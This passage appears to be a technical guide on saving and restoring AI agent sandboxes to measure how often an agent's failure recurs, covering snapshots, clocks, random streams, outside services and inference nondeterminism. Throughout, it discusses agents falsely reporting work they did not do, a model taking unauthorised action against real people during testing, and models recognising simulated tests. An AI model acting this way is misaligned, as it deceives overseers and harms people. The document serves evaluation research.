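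The difference matters when the tester restores often. Restoring step 180 for a hundred branches would take about 42 seconds with E2B and 0.2 seconds with DeltaBox. Both are short compared with the time the model needs to generate 2,000 replies for the last 20 steps of each branch. But a tree search saves and restores at nearly every step, which took 41.5 percent of the total time with E2B and between 1 and 2 percent with DeltaBox.

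The 1.86-millisecond figure also applies only to a worker with a single thread and no other running processes. In the migration, the database server and the copying job are still running, so DeltaBox would have to use the CRIU copy. That took 9.29 milliseconds on average in tests with coding agents, but a database server with several gigabytes in memory might take longer to copy.

A bigger problem for the migration is that DeltaBox saves only the files in the task's own directory. It runs many branches inside one virtual machine, so they share everything outside that directory, and a restore doesn't undo changes there. If the database's files are in the usual system directory, an order that one branch deletes is gone for all of them. The tester would have to move the database into the task directory and start its server as part of the agent's own group of processes. E2B avoids this by giving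 each branch a separate virtual machine.

DeltaBox also uses more memory as it stores more snapshots, because each frozen process keeps old pages that later steps have changed. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. A tester who wants a snapshot for each of the 200 steps can limit the number of frozen processes and let DeltaBox restore the other snapshots from disk.

### Forbidding background processes

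After each turn, *SPROUT* saves changes made anywhere on the machine's disk, including packages and files outside the working directory. To restore, it boots a fresh microVM from that disk. It doesn't need to save memory, because it forbids background processes and its harness waits for every shell command to finish.

If the agent makes several tool calls in one turn, SPROUT saves the disk only after the last one. The model chose all of those calls together, so it could not decide differently between them.

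The main reason for the rule is storage. SPROUT's coding tasks ran on machines with 8 gigabytes of memory, and saving all of it at each of 200 steps would take 1.6 terabytes. Several systems can instead save only the changes. If each step changed 12 percent of the memory, as in Dong and colleagues' measurements, the total would fall to about 200 gigabytes. At their rate for files, the changes to a 10-gigabyte disk would total only about 100 megabytes. Saving only files at every step therefore takes far less storage, although a tester who needs a single snapshot at step 180 can easily store the memory.

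The rule also limits what a test can show. An agent can't start a web server in one step and send it requests in the next. It can't keep a debugger, a Python session or a database transaction open between steps, or start a long job and check on it later. Failures that depend on two programs running at once become rarer, because the agent's jobs no longer run in the background while it works.

Some of the excluded behaviour matters for safety. A tester may want to know whether an agent leaves a process running after someone has told it to stop, or starts one that quietly reverses a person's changes. The harness prevents both, so the tester can't find out whether the agent would do either.

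In the migration, SPROUT's rule would also prevent a failure similar to the false report. An agent might start the comparison as a background job and report that it found no mismatch before the job had finished. Under the rule, the harness would wait for the comparison, so the agent would see the result before writing its report. That alone could lower the measured rate of false reports. The measured rate would be right for a shop whose own harness has the same rule, but possibly too low for any other.

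The tester can check whether she needs to save more than the disk by listing the running processes at the end of each step of the live run. If the agent started none of them, a filesystem snapshot loses none of the agent's running work. Services that start with the machine, such as a database server, still lose what they held in memory and have to recover from their files.

### Choosing a level

| Environment | What to save | What a restore still loses |
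|---|---|---|
| Tools only look things up and change nothing | Conversation text | Nothing in the sandbox |
| The agent edits code in one repository and installs nothing | Conversation and Git difference | Files outside the repository, running processes |
| The agent uses the shell freely, but nothing it starts outlives a step | Conversation and whole filesystem, including mounted volumes | Contents of memory |
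| A few long-running programs in a container | Conversation, filesystem and CRIU copy from the same moment | Outside connections, most hardware devices |
| A database server, background jobs or several services | Conversation and whole virtual machine, with memory and disk from the same moment | Outside connections |
| A search that restores at nearly every step | Conversation, file layers and frozen processes, as in DeltaBox | Changes outside the task directory, outside connections |

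The migration belongs in the fifth row. A filesystem snapshot would not save its running database server and copying job, and the tester has less to overlook when saving a whole virtual machine than when using CRIU.

Even that snapshot leaves out the payment service's records and the server that runs the model. It restores the login token with its old expiry time. It also restores any random number generators held in memory, so they start from the same state in every branch.

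## Clocks, random numbers and login tokens after a restore

Suppose the tester saves the migration's virtual machine at step 180, at 14:00, and starts a branch from it an hour later. The files, memory and running processes match the live run at step 180. But the login token expired at 14:40, so the payment service will reject it whatever time the restored machine's clock shows.

### Wall clock and monotonic clock

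Linux keeps a wall clock, which gives the date and time, and a monotonic clock, which counts seconds from an arbitrary starting point and can't be set by any program. Programs need the wall clock for expiry dates, log entries and schedules. They should measure durations, such as a 30-second timeout, with the monotonic clock, though some use the wall clock instead.

If a tester saves a state at 14:00 and restores it at 15:00, the clock readings depend on what the tester saved. A virtual machine's snapshot includes its own kernel's clocks, so those clocks usually continue from 14:00 until something corrects the wall clock. Processes that CRIU restores in a container use the host's kernel, so their wall clock reads 15:00.

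If the clock jumps forward an hour after a restore, the replay can hit errors that never happened in the live run. A script that was waiting for a database lock until 14:00:30 by the wall clock gives up at once. A cleanup job due at 14:30 may run immediately or not at all, depending on the scheduler. After a longer gap, even a correct query can return different results. If an agent restored on Friday from Monday's snapshot queries "orders from the last 24 hours", it finds none of Monday's orders.

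The monotonic clock can go wrong in the other direction. Say it read 200,000 seconds when the tester saved the container, and a process was set to time out at 200,030. If she restores the container on a host that started 5,000 seconds ago, the process waits more than two days instead of 30 seconds.

### Setting the clock back

Linux can correct the monotonic clock with a time namespace, which gives a group of processes their own offset from the host's clock. In this example the offset would be 195,000 seconds. The feature was added for container migration and restores, according to the Linux man page *time_namespaces(7)*. The restoring program has to set the offset before any process enters the namespace, because the kernel rejects later changes. The kernel developers left the wall clock out of time namespaces because of the complexity and overhead.

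Another method is to intercept a program's calls to the standard time functions and return an adjusted time, as libraries such as libfaketime do. This doesn't work for programs that get the time directly from the kernel, as many Go programs do. The kernel also still stamps new files with the real time, so if the adjusted time is an hour behind, a file the program has just written may appear to be from an hour in the future.

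In a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the program that runs the machine) can set the clock for the whole machine, so the time programs read agrees with the dates on files. The tester can set it to 14:00 on Monday and let it run normally from there. She also has to turn off time synchronisation inside the machine, or the clock may jump to the real time partway through a branch.

None of these methods changes the payment service's clock. With the local clock at 14:00, the migration script calculates that its token has 40 minutes left and does not renew it, but the service rejects the token as expired. If the agent checks the date, the token still looks valid, and the agent may spend its remaining steps on a problem that the restore created. Certificates, which prove a server's identity, can fail in a similar way. If the service replaced its certificate on Wednesday, a machine restored on Friday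 with its clock set to Monday will treat the new certificate as not yet valid and refuse to connect.

Setting the clock back works well if every service is inside the sandbox, as in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. For the migration, the tester should use the real time and give each branch a valid token. Replacing the old token can be awkward because copies may be in a file, a running process's memory and the agent's context. It is easier to keep the real token outside the sandbox from the start and have a small program on the host add it to outgoing requests. The agent may still notice that its earlier logs are from Monday while the clock shows Friday. Starting the branches within minutes of taking the snapshot avoids most of these problems.

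### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Random number generators are harder to check than clocks because their state is usually invisible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured what happens when a snapshot omits a generator's state. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, and wrote their own code to save and restore its tasks. They replaced the language model with a script that had the correct answers, so the model could not cause any differences. The script retried failed tool calls, making up to ten attempts per slot.

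The tests covered 24 states across six subject areas, with two different numbers of hidden slots, saved either one third or two thirds of the way through the task. They checked restores by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the saved data. With random tool failures turned off, five restored copies had identical hashes in all 144 checks. Comparing hashes also detected all 45 deliberate single-field changes.

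They then made tools fail at random, either 5 percent or 20 percent of the time. The restored copies still had identical hashes, but their continuations differed from each other in 17 of the 24 states at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one. Each tool call drew a number from a random stream shared by the whole process. The snapshot didn't record the live run's position in that stream, so a hash of the saved data couldn't reflect it.

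In a second experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp controlled the seed, the number that sets where a random number generator starts. The table shows the number of states, out of 24, in which each continuation differed from the live run.

| Continuation | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| New run from the beginning with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, same seed | 0 | 0 |
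| Snapshot restored into a process with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Snapshot restored together with the stream's position | 0 | 0 |

When five copies of a snapshot were restored with the same seed, they agreed with each other in all 24 states, including those where they differed from the live run. Suppose the live run had used 300 random numbers before the snapshot. It continues with number 301, but every restored copy starts again at number 1, so the copies all differ from the live run in the same way.

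Restoring the seed without the position in the random number stream was hardly better than using unrelated random numbers. The restored copies differed from the live run in 38 and 83 percent of states, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that two independent streams would have produced different continuations in about 45 and 84 percent.

The final grade never changed. The script kept retrying, so an extra tool failure added a call but did not affect its answer. A language model might react differently. In the migration, two failed payment lookups in a row could lead the agent to skip the comparison and still report it. The experiment had no model, so it can't show how often a lost stream position changes an agent's behaviour.

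### Branches that are too alike

A snapshot of the whole virtual machine avoids this error for running processes. However, all branches restored from it draw the same "random" numbers, which can cause problems when they contact anything they share.

Brooker (2022) points out that many systems use random identifiers (UUIDs) as database keys and request IDs, on the assumption that no two machines will generate the same one. However, two branches restored from the same snapshot can generate identical UUIDs. Payment services often use a request ID to recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who clicks twice is charged only once. If two branches each issue a test refund with the same ID, the service may return the first branch's result to the second and make no new refund. The slides for *#snapsafety* (2024), a FOSDEM talk by AWS engineers, describe a similar problem with databases, in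 which several restored machines modify entries under the same identifier.

Encryption also relies on unique random numbers. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) lists secrets and nonces among the things that restored copies may duplicate. A nonce is a number that an encryption method must use only once. If two branches encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper may be able to learn something about both.

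Linux has its own random number generator, which programs can read through a special file called /dev/urandom. Firecracker's guidance on restored copies, *random for clones*, explains that the kernel mixes in numbers from the processor's hardware generator, if it has one, and the timing of events such as interrupts. Copies should therefore produce different random numbers after running for a while. According to the guidance, this is less certain immediately after a restore, when they have had little time to gather new randomness.

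The virtual machine generation identifier (VMGenID) is a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor provides to the guest and changes whenever it restores or copies the machine. According to Firecracker, which added the feature for x86_64 processors, Linux has used this change since version 5.18 as a signal to reseed the kernel's random number generator. A program that draws a number after a restore but before the kernel reseeds can still get a duplicate.

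Reseeding the kernel's random number generator also doesn't reseed the generators inside programs. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, notes that these generators, and any UUIDs already in memory, stay identical across copies of a machine. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes how programs can watch for a new identifier and then reseed themselves, but developers have to add code for this. AWS advises its users to choose libraries that read from the kernel's generator, such as Node.js's crypto.randomBytes. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works with snapshots.

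### Same stream or new stream

For exact replay, each program must draw the same random numbers as in the live run, so the tester restores every generator at its saved position. VMGenID interferes with this by changing the kernel's random numbers after every restore. Turning VMGenID off may not be enough if the kernel also mixes in numbers from the processor. In that case, the tester has to record what programs read from the kernel's generator during the live run and supply the same values in the replay, as rr does.

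Programs that don't appear to use randomness can still behave differently between runs. Python, for instance, picks a random number each time it starts and uses it to organise text in memory. Two runs of the same script can therefore print the same set of order numbers in a different sequence, which changes the agent's context. Setting the PYTHONHASHSEED variable to a fixed number prevents this.

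To estimate a failure rate, the tester gives each branch its own independent random number stream for draws after step 180. Earlier draws are part of the saved state, so if the script had already picked 50 orders to inspect, every branch keeps those 50. Reusing the live run's stream is especially misleading because she chose that run for its failure. If its stream was about to make two payment lookups fail, they would fail in every branch, and the measured rate would reflect one run's bad luck.

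The tester can create the new streams simply by recording one master seed and calculating each branch's seed by hashing the master seed with the branch number and the program's name. The harness sends these seeds to running programs after the restore and before the agent's next step. Starting the branches a few numbers apart in a single stream doesn't work, because they would read mostly the same numbers. Some programs, including many database servers, have no command for replacing their internal generator. The tester can restart such a program if losing its memory doesn't matter, or accept that the branches share that one stream.

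### Timing, machine load and time limits

A branch can differ from the live run even when every stored byte and every random stream matches, because the snapshot does not capture how fast things happen. In the migration, the agent may count the copied orders while the background job is still running. The count then depends on how many batches the job has finished, which depends on how busy the machine is and how long the model takes to reply.

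Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, are another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that AgentCE-Bench's standard runner runs tasks in several threads that share one random stream. Even with the right seed and position, which task gets the next number depends on which thread draws from the stream first. They avoided this in their seeded experiment by using a single thread. Giving each task its own stream would also work.

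Time limits can turn a small delay into a different outcome. Suppose the harness stops any command after 60 seconds, and the agent's comparison of orders and payments normally takes 50. If the tester runs a hundred branches on one host, the comparison may take 70 seconds in some of them, and the agent receives an error instead of a result. Suppose this happens in 10 percent of branches, and the agent makes the false report in 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5 percent, about twice what it would be without the timeouts.

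Several groups have measured how much resources affect agents' scores, mostly on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared six resource settings and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous. The top models on leaderboards for such benchmarks are often only a few points apart. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

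Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the memory and time limits. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 73.9 to 83.1 percent and GPT-5.2's from 62.7 to 74.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gains came from a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. The logs showed that slow replies and retries from the model server used up part of the time limit. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed.

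Time limits can make one harness look much better than another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as much time, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5.

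These experiments measured complete runs, so they don't show how much load changes a 20-step branch. A short branch has fewer chances to hit a timeout, but a single timeout at step 180 could decide whether the agent runs the comparison. The tester should give each branch the same processors, memory and command limits as the live run, and run only as many branches at once as the host can handle without slowing down. If she compares two histories, she should interleave their branches so that a busy hour affects both equally. She can check whether the branches ran at the live run's speed by recording how long each command takes.

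The harness usually runs outside the sandbox, so its overall time limit also needs to be restored separately. If the live run had used three hours and 50 minutes of a four-hour limit by step 180, each branch should start with ten minutes left. With a new four-hour limit, the agent would have time for a comparison it may have skipped in the live run because time was short.

Longer limits reduce accidental timeouts but also change what the test measures. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up, and its developers require new runs whenever the resources change. Likewise, if the tester raises the command limit from 60 seconds to ten minutes, she should start a new count, because the earlier branches ran under a different limit.

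## Outside services that cannot be saved

If the agent issued a test refund for order 4127 at step 190, the payment service still lists the refund after the tester restores the sandbox to step 180. *Safe to Resume?* points out that a restored run can therefore combine states from different moments that would not occur together in an uninterrupted run.

### Why safe retries stop being safe

Because a payment service recognises a repeated request by its identifier, a program whose connection fails can safely send the request again.

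This works when the program stores the identifier and resends exactly the same request. An agent restored to a point before the request has to write it again and may choose a different identifier. If it does, the service treats the request as new and repeats the action.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their identifiers. The bank made the transfer twice in all ten trials in which the agent was restored to a point before the transfer, and never in ten trials without a restore. The experiment is small and covers one model, but the problem seems widespread, because the researchers also examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

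Branches can also have the opposite problem, described earlier, of using the same identifier for separate requests. Which problem occurs depends on where the identifier comes from. A script with a restored random number generator will probably repeat the identifier, but a model writing the request may not. The harness could prevent double refunds by calculating the identifier from the action and the order number. But then every branch that refunds order 4127 would get the live run's result back, which suits an exact replay better than a fresh continuation.

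Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the intent is the same, the agent gets the recorded response. If the intent differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not built this yet, and the model could make mistakes in the comparison. The system would protect the shop's money, but a tester who wants fresh continuations still needs somewhere to send the calls that differ.

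She can replace the payment service with something she controls, or keep the real one and limit or reverse what the agent does to it.

### A private copy in the sandbox

If the service runs inside the sandbox, the snapshot includes it and a restore removes the refund. *Business Arena (2026)*, a benchmark in which agents run businesses, keeps its whole marketplace in a database. For each branch, it restores a separate copy of the marketplace, the agent's files and the exact context for the next request, and it checks fingerprints of the saved data before calling the model.

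The shop can't get the payment provider's software, so the tester has to write a substitute. The documentation alone may not have enough detail for her to do this well. *MCP-Persona (2026)* built substitutes for personal apps and checked 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. It first reconstructed the state before each call, so that any difference in the response came from the tool itself. A comparison version written only from the documentation returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes and formats.

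Those errors could affect the result in the migration. If the real service returns an error stating that the agent has reached a request limit and should retry in 30 seconds, the agent can wait, but if the copy returns only "request failed", the agent may give up on the comparison and still report it.

The copy also needs the payment records as they stood at step 180. An export made on Friday must leave out later payments and show order 4127 as not yet refunded. Ideally, the agent uses the copy throughout the live run, starting at step 1. If the tester introduces the copy at step 180, the agent's context already holds many replies from the real service, and any difference in wording or speed will stand out.

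### Stored responses

Answering the agent's calls from the recording of the live run is much less work, but it fails when a branch makes a call that isn't in the recording. In the migration, the agent never ran the comparison during the live run, so the recording probably lacks most of the payment lookups that the comparison needs. A branch that tries to run the comparison will get errors. Some agents may respond by skipping the comparison and claiming to have done it, so the missing responses could cause the failure that the tester wants to count.

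*Firefly (2026)*, which produces training data from real web services, simulates those services using stored responses. Its simulator first looks for an identical stored call. If there is none, a language model compares the new call with the most similar stored ones. It returns a stored response unchanged if the two calls mean the same thing, writes a new one if they differ in a small detail such as the file format, and returns an error if the request is really new. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9 percent were exact copies of real ones. This share was measured on Firefly's own tasks and could be much lower for a branch that departs early from the live run.

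A plain store of responses also doesn't reflect the agent's own actions. After a refund, the next lookup would still show the order as paid. The tester can fill in missing responses by looking up every order in advance through a read-only login, but once she adds code to track refunds, she has more or less built a private copy of the service.

Recorded messages from people have the same limits. *SecondChance (2026)*, a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, uses a simulated user to respond to what the agent says in each new branch, instead of replaying a user's recorded replies. However, simulated users may be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks (2026)* found that customer service agents succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real users and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the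 start and tolerated the agent's errors.

### A language model that plays the service

A language model can also stand in for the service and answer requests that nobody recorded. Petri, an open-source tool for testing models, does this. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. One model, the auditor, sets up a scenario for the model under test, writes the user's messages and makes up the tool results. The tools have names, descriptions and parameters, but no working code.

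The state of a simulated service is just text, so the tester can rewind it by deleting what came later. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a rollback returns the tested model's history to an earlier message, removing the abandoned branch. The auditor's own history still includes that branch, which helps it try several approaches from the same position, as the feature is meant to allow.

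An auditor that has already watched the agent skip the comparison may write its next payment results differently. Later branches would then depend on earlier ones, which is a problem for estimating a failure rate. For the migration, the tester should start every branch with a new auditor that has seen only the first 179 steps. Stored model replies could also make branches depend on each other, but since Petri 3.0.6, Meridian Labs has kept these replies separate for each rollback branch, even if the input is identical.

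Rolling back the conversation undoes only what the auditor made up. Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* explains how to add tools that query a real database or send real web requests. Rolling back doesn't undo a request that one of these tools has already sent.

A model's made-up results can be hard to tell from real ones if it has enough to work from. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They replayed the last turn of each session with simulated tools, then showed another model the real and simulated versions and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator had four aids:

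- the original session, so that it could repeat real results, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could actually run commands that needed nothing outside
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The original session helps less if the new run takes a very different path. A branch that runs the missing comparison takes such a path, so the exported payment records would help more with the migration.

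In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model write the later user messages and tool results. A judge compared the continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42 percent of the time. The unaltered source sessions scored 43 percent, and scenarios made up from scratch scored 29 percent. But the continuations had at most three exchanges. Over a 20-step branch, the model has many more chances to write something that contradicts its earlier output.

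Simulated results can be realistic but wrong. If the simulator generates a payment of €39 for a €49 order, an honest agent will report a mismatch that doesn't exist. *Gecko (2026)* measured a related effect by having a language model judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judge recognised 96.7 percent of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3 percent when they used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 percent of failures with both.

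### Undoing changes in the real service

A tester who keeps the real service can try to reverse the agent's changes before each restore. An operation that reverses an earlier one, such as deleting a record the agent added, is called a compensating action. Database researchers use the term "saga" for a long task made of small steps that each have their own compensating action.

*Planarian* combines this with the saved files and processes described earlier. It has three operations:

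- Snapshot saves the sandbox and notes how many calls the agent has made to the outside service.
- Rollback reverses every later outside call, starting with the newest, and then restores the sandbox.
- Fork starts another sandbox from the saved files and processes and leaves the first one running.

The reversals depend on a proxy, a program between the harness and the service that handles every outside call. The proxy in *Planarian* works with SQL databases. If the agent changes the status of order 4127 from "pending" to "migrated", the proxy turns the request into three statements. The first saves the old row, the second makes the change, and the third records the keys of the affected rows. The database runs all three as a single transaction, so it can't make the change without saving what is needed to reverse it.

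To undo the change, the proxy writes the old row back. It restores rows the agent deleted from the saved copy, and uses the recorded keys to delete rows the agent added. It handles requests one at a time so that it can undo them in reverse order.

This adds little time, mainly because the system can save the sandbox while the agent waits for the model's next reply. Taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1 percent to the completion time of nine system administration tasks and less than 3 percent to that of 16 software build tasks. On 50 database tasks, saving and restoring both the sandbox and the database added 3 percent. The proxy's extra statements made each database request take 1.3 times as long, but the requests were so short that this accounted for less than 0.3 percent of the total time. *Planarian* measured these times by repeating recorded tool calls, so it did not test whether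 the system changes an agent's decisions.

The proxy can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has since read. It refuses any request that it doesn't know how to reverse. This is safe, but an agent that could send receipts in the live run gets an error when it tries to send one in the branch.

Prices can change before a tester reverses a transaction. If the agent converts €1,000 into dollars on Monday and the tester converts the money back on Friday, the account won't return to exactly €1,000 because Friday's exchange rate applies. Refunding a charge restores the balance but leaves both the charge and the refund in the payment service's records, so an agent that runs the comparison in the next branch finds two entries that did not exist at step 180.

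Another limit is that *Planarian* guarantees a consistent restore only if nobody else changes the data that the agent can see or edit. If an employee corrects the delivery address on order 4127 after the agent has updated the order's status, the proxy may erase the correction when it writes the old row back. That would be a serious mistake in a shop that is still taking orders.

Other people may also have acted on the agent's output. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that proposes meeting times from out-of-date calendars and then sends invitations. The step that found the times is easy to restore, but the invitations remain and may be for times that a correct search would never have offered. In such cases, their system reruns the whole task instead of restoring only part of it. In the migration, if the warehouse ships a parcel because the agent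 marked the order as paid, restoring the database row won't bring the parcel back.

The tester should therefore decide before the live run which calls she can reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)* suggests classifying actions as fully, partly or not reversible and requiring explicit permission for the last group. She should also write the reversals herself, because *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) (2026)* warns that a language model asked to find an undo operation or its input values can make them up. *Always-On Agents (2026)* surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state and found only 27 with any way to roll back, so she may have to build much of this from scratch.

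### Holding actions back or leaving the service live

An action doesn't need to be undone if it never reaches the service. *Cordon (2026)* separates changes to local files and settings, which it can roll back, from outside effects such as messages and payments, which it holds in a queue until it commits them. A tester can run a branch this way and discard the queue at the end.

It is hard to decide what to tell the agent while its refund is waiting. A real refund returns a reference number, and a later lookup shows the refund. If the agent learns only that its refund is waiting, it may stop and ask for help, or send the refund again. If the harness makes up a reference number, the tester is again simulating the service.

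For the false report, she may be able to avoid the problem by ending each branch as soon as the agent writes its progress report, which may come before any new refund. Some branches will request a refund first, and she should count those separately because she doesn't know what they would have reported.

Leaving the service live gives the most realistic replies, but they reflect the service's current state rather than its state during the live run. If a customer has disputed a payment since then, an agent that does the comparison honestly will find a mismatch that the original agent could not have found. A read-only login prevents new refunds, but it also changes what the agent can do, so a branch that tries to issue a refund will get a permission error.

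A branch with full access to outside services can do real damage, and each time a tester restores a failure, the agent gets another chance to repeat it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at AISI in which a model being tested on cybersecurity tasks took unauthorised action against real people outside the test. To find out why, they resumed the run from summaries of its history made just before key events, but had another model without internet access write all the tool results. Williams and colleagues also rule out live systems for testing an unreleased model, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

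### Separate accounts for parallel branches

If a hundred branches share one payment account, they affect each other even when each has its own sandbox. Suppose branch 12 refunds order 4127. Branch 40 then looks up the order, sees a refund it never made and reports a mismatch. Branch 41 tries to issue the refund itself and gets an error. The outcomes depend on which branch went first, so they are no longer independent.

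Compensating actions make this worse if the branches run at the same time. Suppose branch A changes an order's status from "pending" to "migrated", and branch B then changes it to "checked". If A finishes first and restores "pending", it wipes out B's change while B is still working. For this reason, *Planarian* doesn't let a forked sandbox use a service that offers only undo. The service must be able to create its own branches, as the databases Neon and Dolt can.

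Otherwise, the tester needs a separate copy or test account for each branch, or has to run the branches one after another and undo the changes each time. Each test account must hold the same payments, and the agent's context still contains the account number and payment references from the live run. The harness can translate these in both directions, so the agent keeps seeing the old numbers while its requests reach the new account.

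### When the replacement changes the agent's behaviour

An agent that notices something odd about a service may conclude that it is being tested. In one of the sessions that Lim and Neo continued, the tested model remarked that a made-up file fingerprint looked like a "fake mocked value". Their 900 runs included only five uncertain cases of such remarks, and no model said outright that it was being tested.

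Statements that tool results were fabricated were far more common in a second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, which used 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 89 percent of runs, in GPT-5.6 Sol's in 24 percent, and in six other models' in less than 10 percent. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis of the resumed incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

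It is less clear how much this suspicion changes what agents do. *SayDo (2026)* tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But the runs that raise suspicion may also have more obvious dangers, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

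Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) changed the simulation's realism directly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They had Petri's auditor draft several versions of each message or tool result, revise them using feedback from a copy of the tested model, and keep the most realistic one. Across 149 scenarios, misbehaviour increased for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but decreased for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase for Opus 4.8 came from agents reporting actions they had not performed, as in the migration. The more realistic runs were also longer and more gradual, which gave agents more opportunity to misreport, so the increase can't be attributed to realism alone. Still, a tester using a crude simulation might have missed these false reports.

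Differences in the environment can distort a measured rate even if the agent suspects nothing. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by having it continue conversations from an earlier model. Their worst prediction was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies more than the simulated tools, and they have since fixed that software. Without such differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

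The tester can check whether her replacement makes the agent suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study (2026)* distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as odd tool responses. An agent that finds the task itself suspicious would probably also find it suspicious in real use, so this does less harm to a test. In the migration, the task is the same in the live run and the branches, so if the agent's reasoning mentions a test much more often in the branches, the likely cause is the restore or the replacement service. She can find out which by restoring a few branches with read-only access to the real service and comparing those too. A low count is weaker evidence that the agent isn't suspicious, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

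## Why a model at temperature zero gives different answers

Even if the tester restores the sandbox perfectly at step 180 and gives the branch a good copy of the payment service, the same request at temperature zero can get a different reply than it did in the live run. Each token's score comes from a very large number of rounded additions, and the model server doesn't always do them in the same order.

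### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with limited digits and round whatever doesn't fit. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the digits after the first. That gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. From 256 to 512 the values are 2 apart, so the format can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

To add 256, 1 and 1 from left to right, a processor first gets 257 and has to round it. This is exactly halfway between two available values, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, nothing needs rounding:

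(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Reduction order is the order in which a processor adds up a list of numbers. Its effect is usually smaller in practice than in this example, because most software adds at higher precision. Modular's *amd_4wave_split_k_matmul* describes a kernel, which here means a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), not the Linux kernel. It keeps its partial sums in float32, a 32-bit format, and converts only the total to the output format. The code in *batch invariant*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source model server vLLM, also calculates in float32 and then converts back.

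Float32 has 23 bits after the first digit, so the sum above would go wrong only from 16,777,216 upwards. Sums of fractions still have small rounding errors in their last digits, and the order of addition affects the size of those errors. Converting the total back to bfloat16 usually removes the difference. For example, 256.4000 and 256.4001 both become 256. Occasionally the conversion makes a tiny difference much larger, as when 256.9999 becomes 256 and 257.0001 becomes 258.

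### Why random thread timing is not the main cause

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that a common explanation for these differing answers is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Willison, in a blog post with the same title, wrote that he had believed this explanation, as had many others, but found the correction convincing.

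Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. If random timing caused a model's answers to differ at temperature zero, these results should have varied too.

Adding numbers in a random order requires an atomic add, which lets many processor cores add to the same number in no fixed order. According to Thinking Machines, the typical forward pass, which computes token scores from the input text, contains no atomic adds. Its kernels give each core a fixed share of the work and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. However, Joshi and colleagues note that some libraries use atomic operations for speed.

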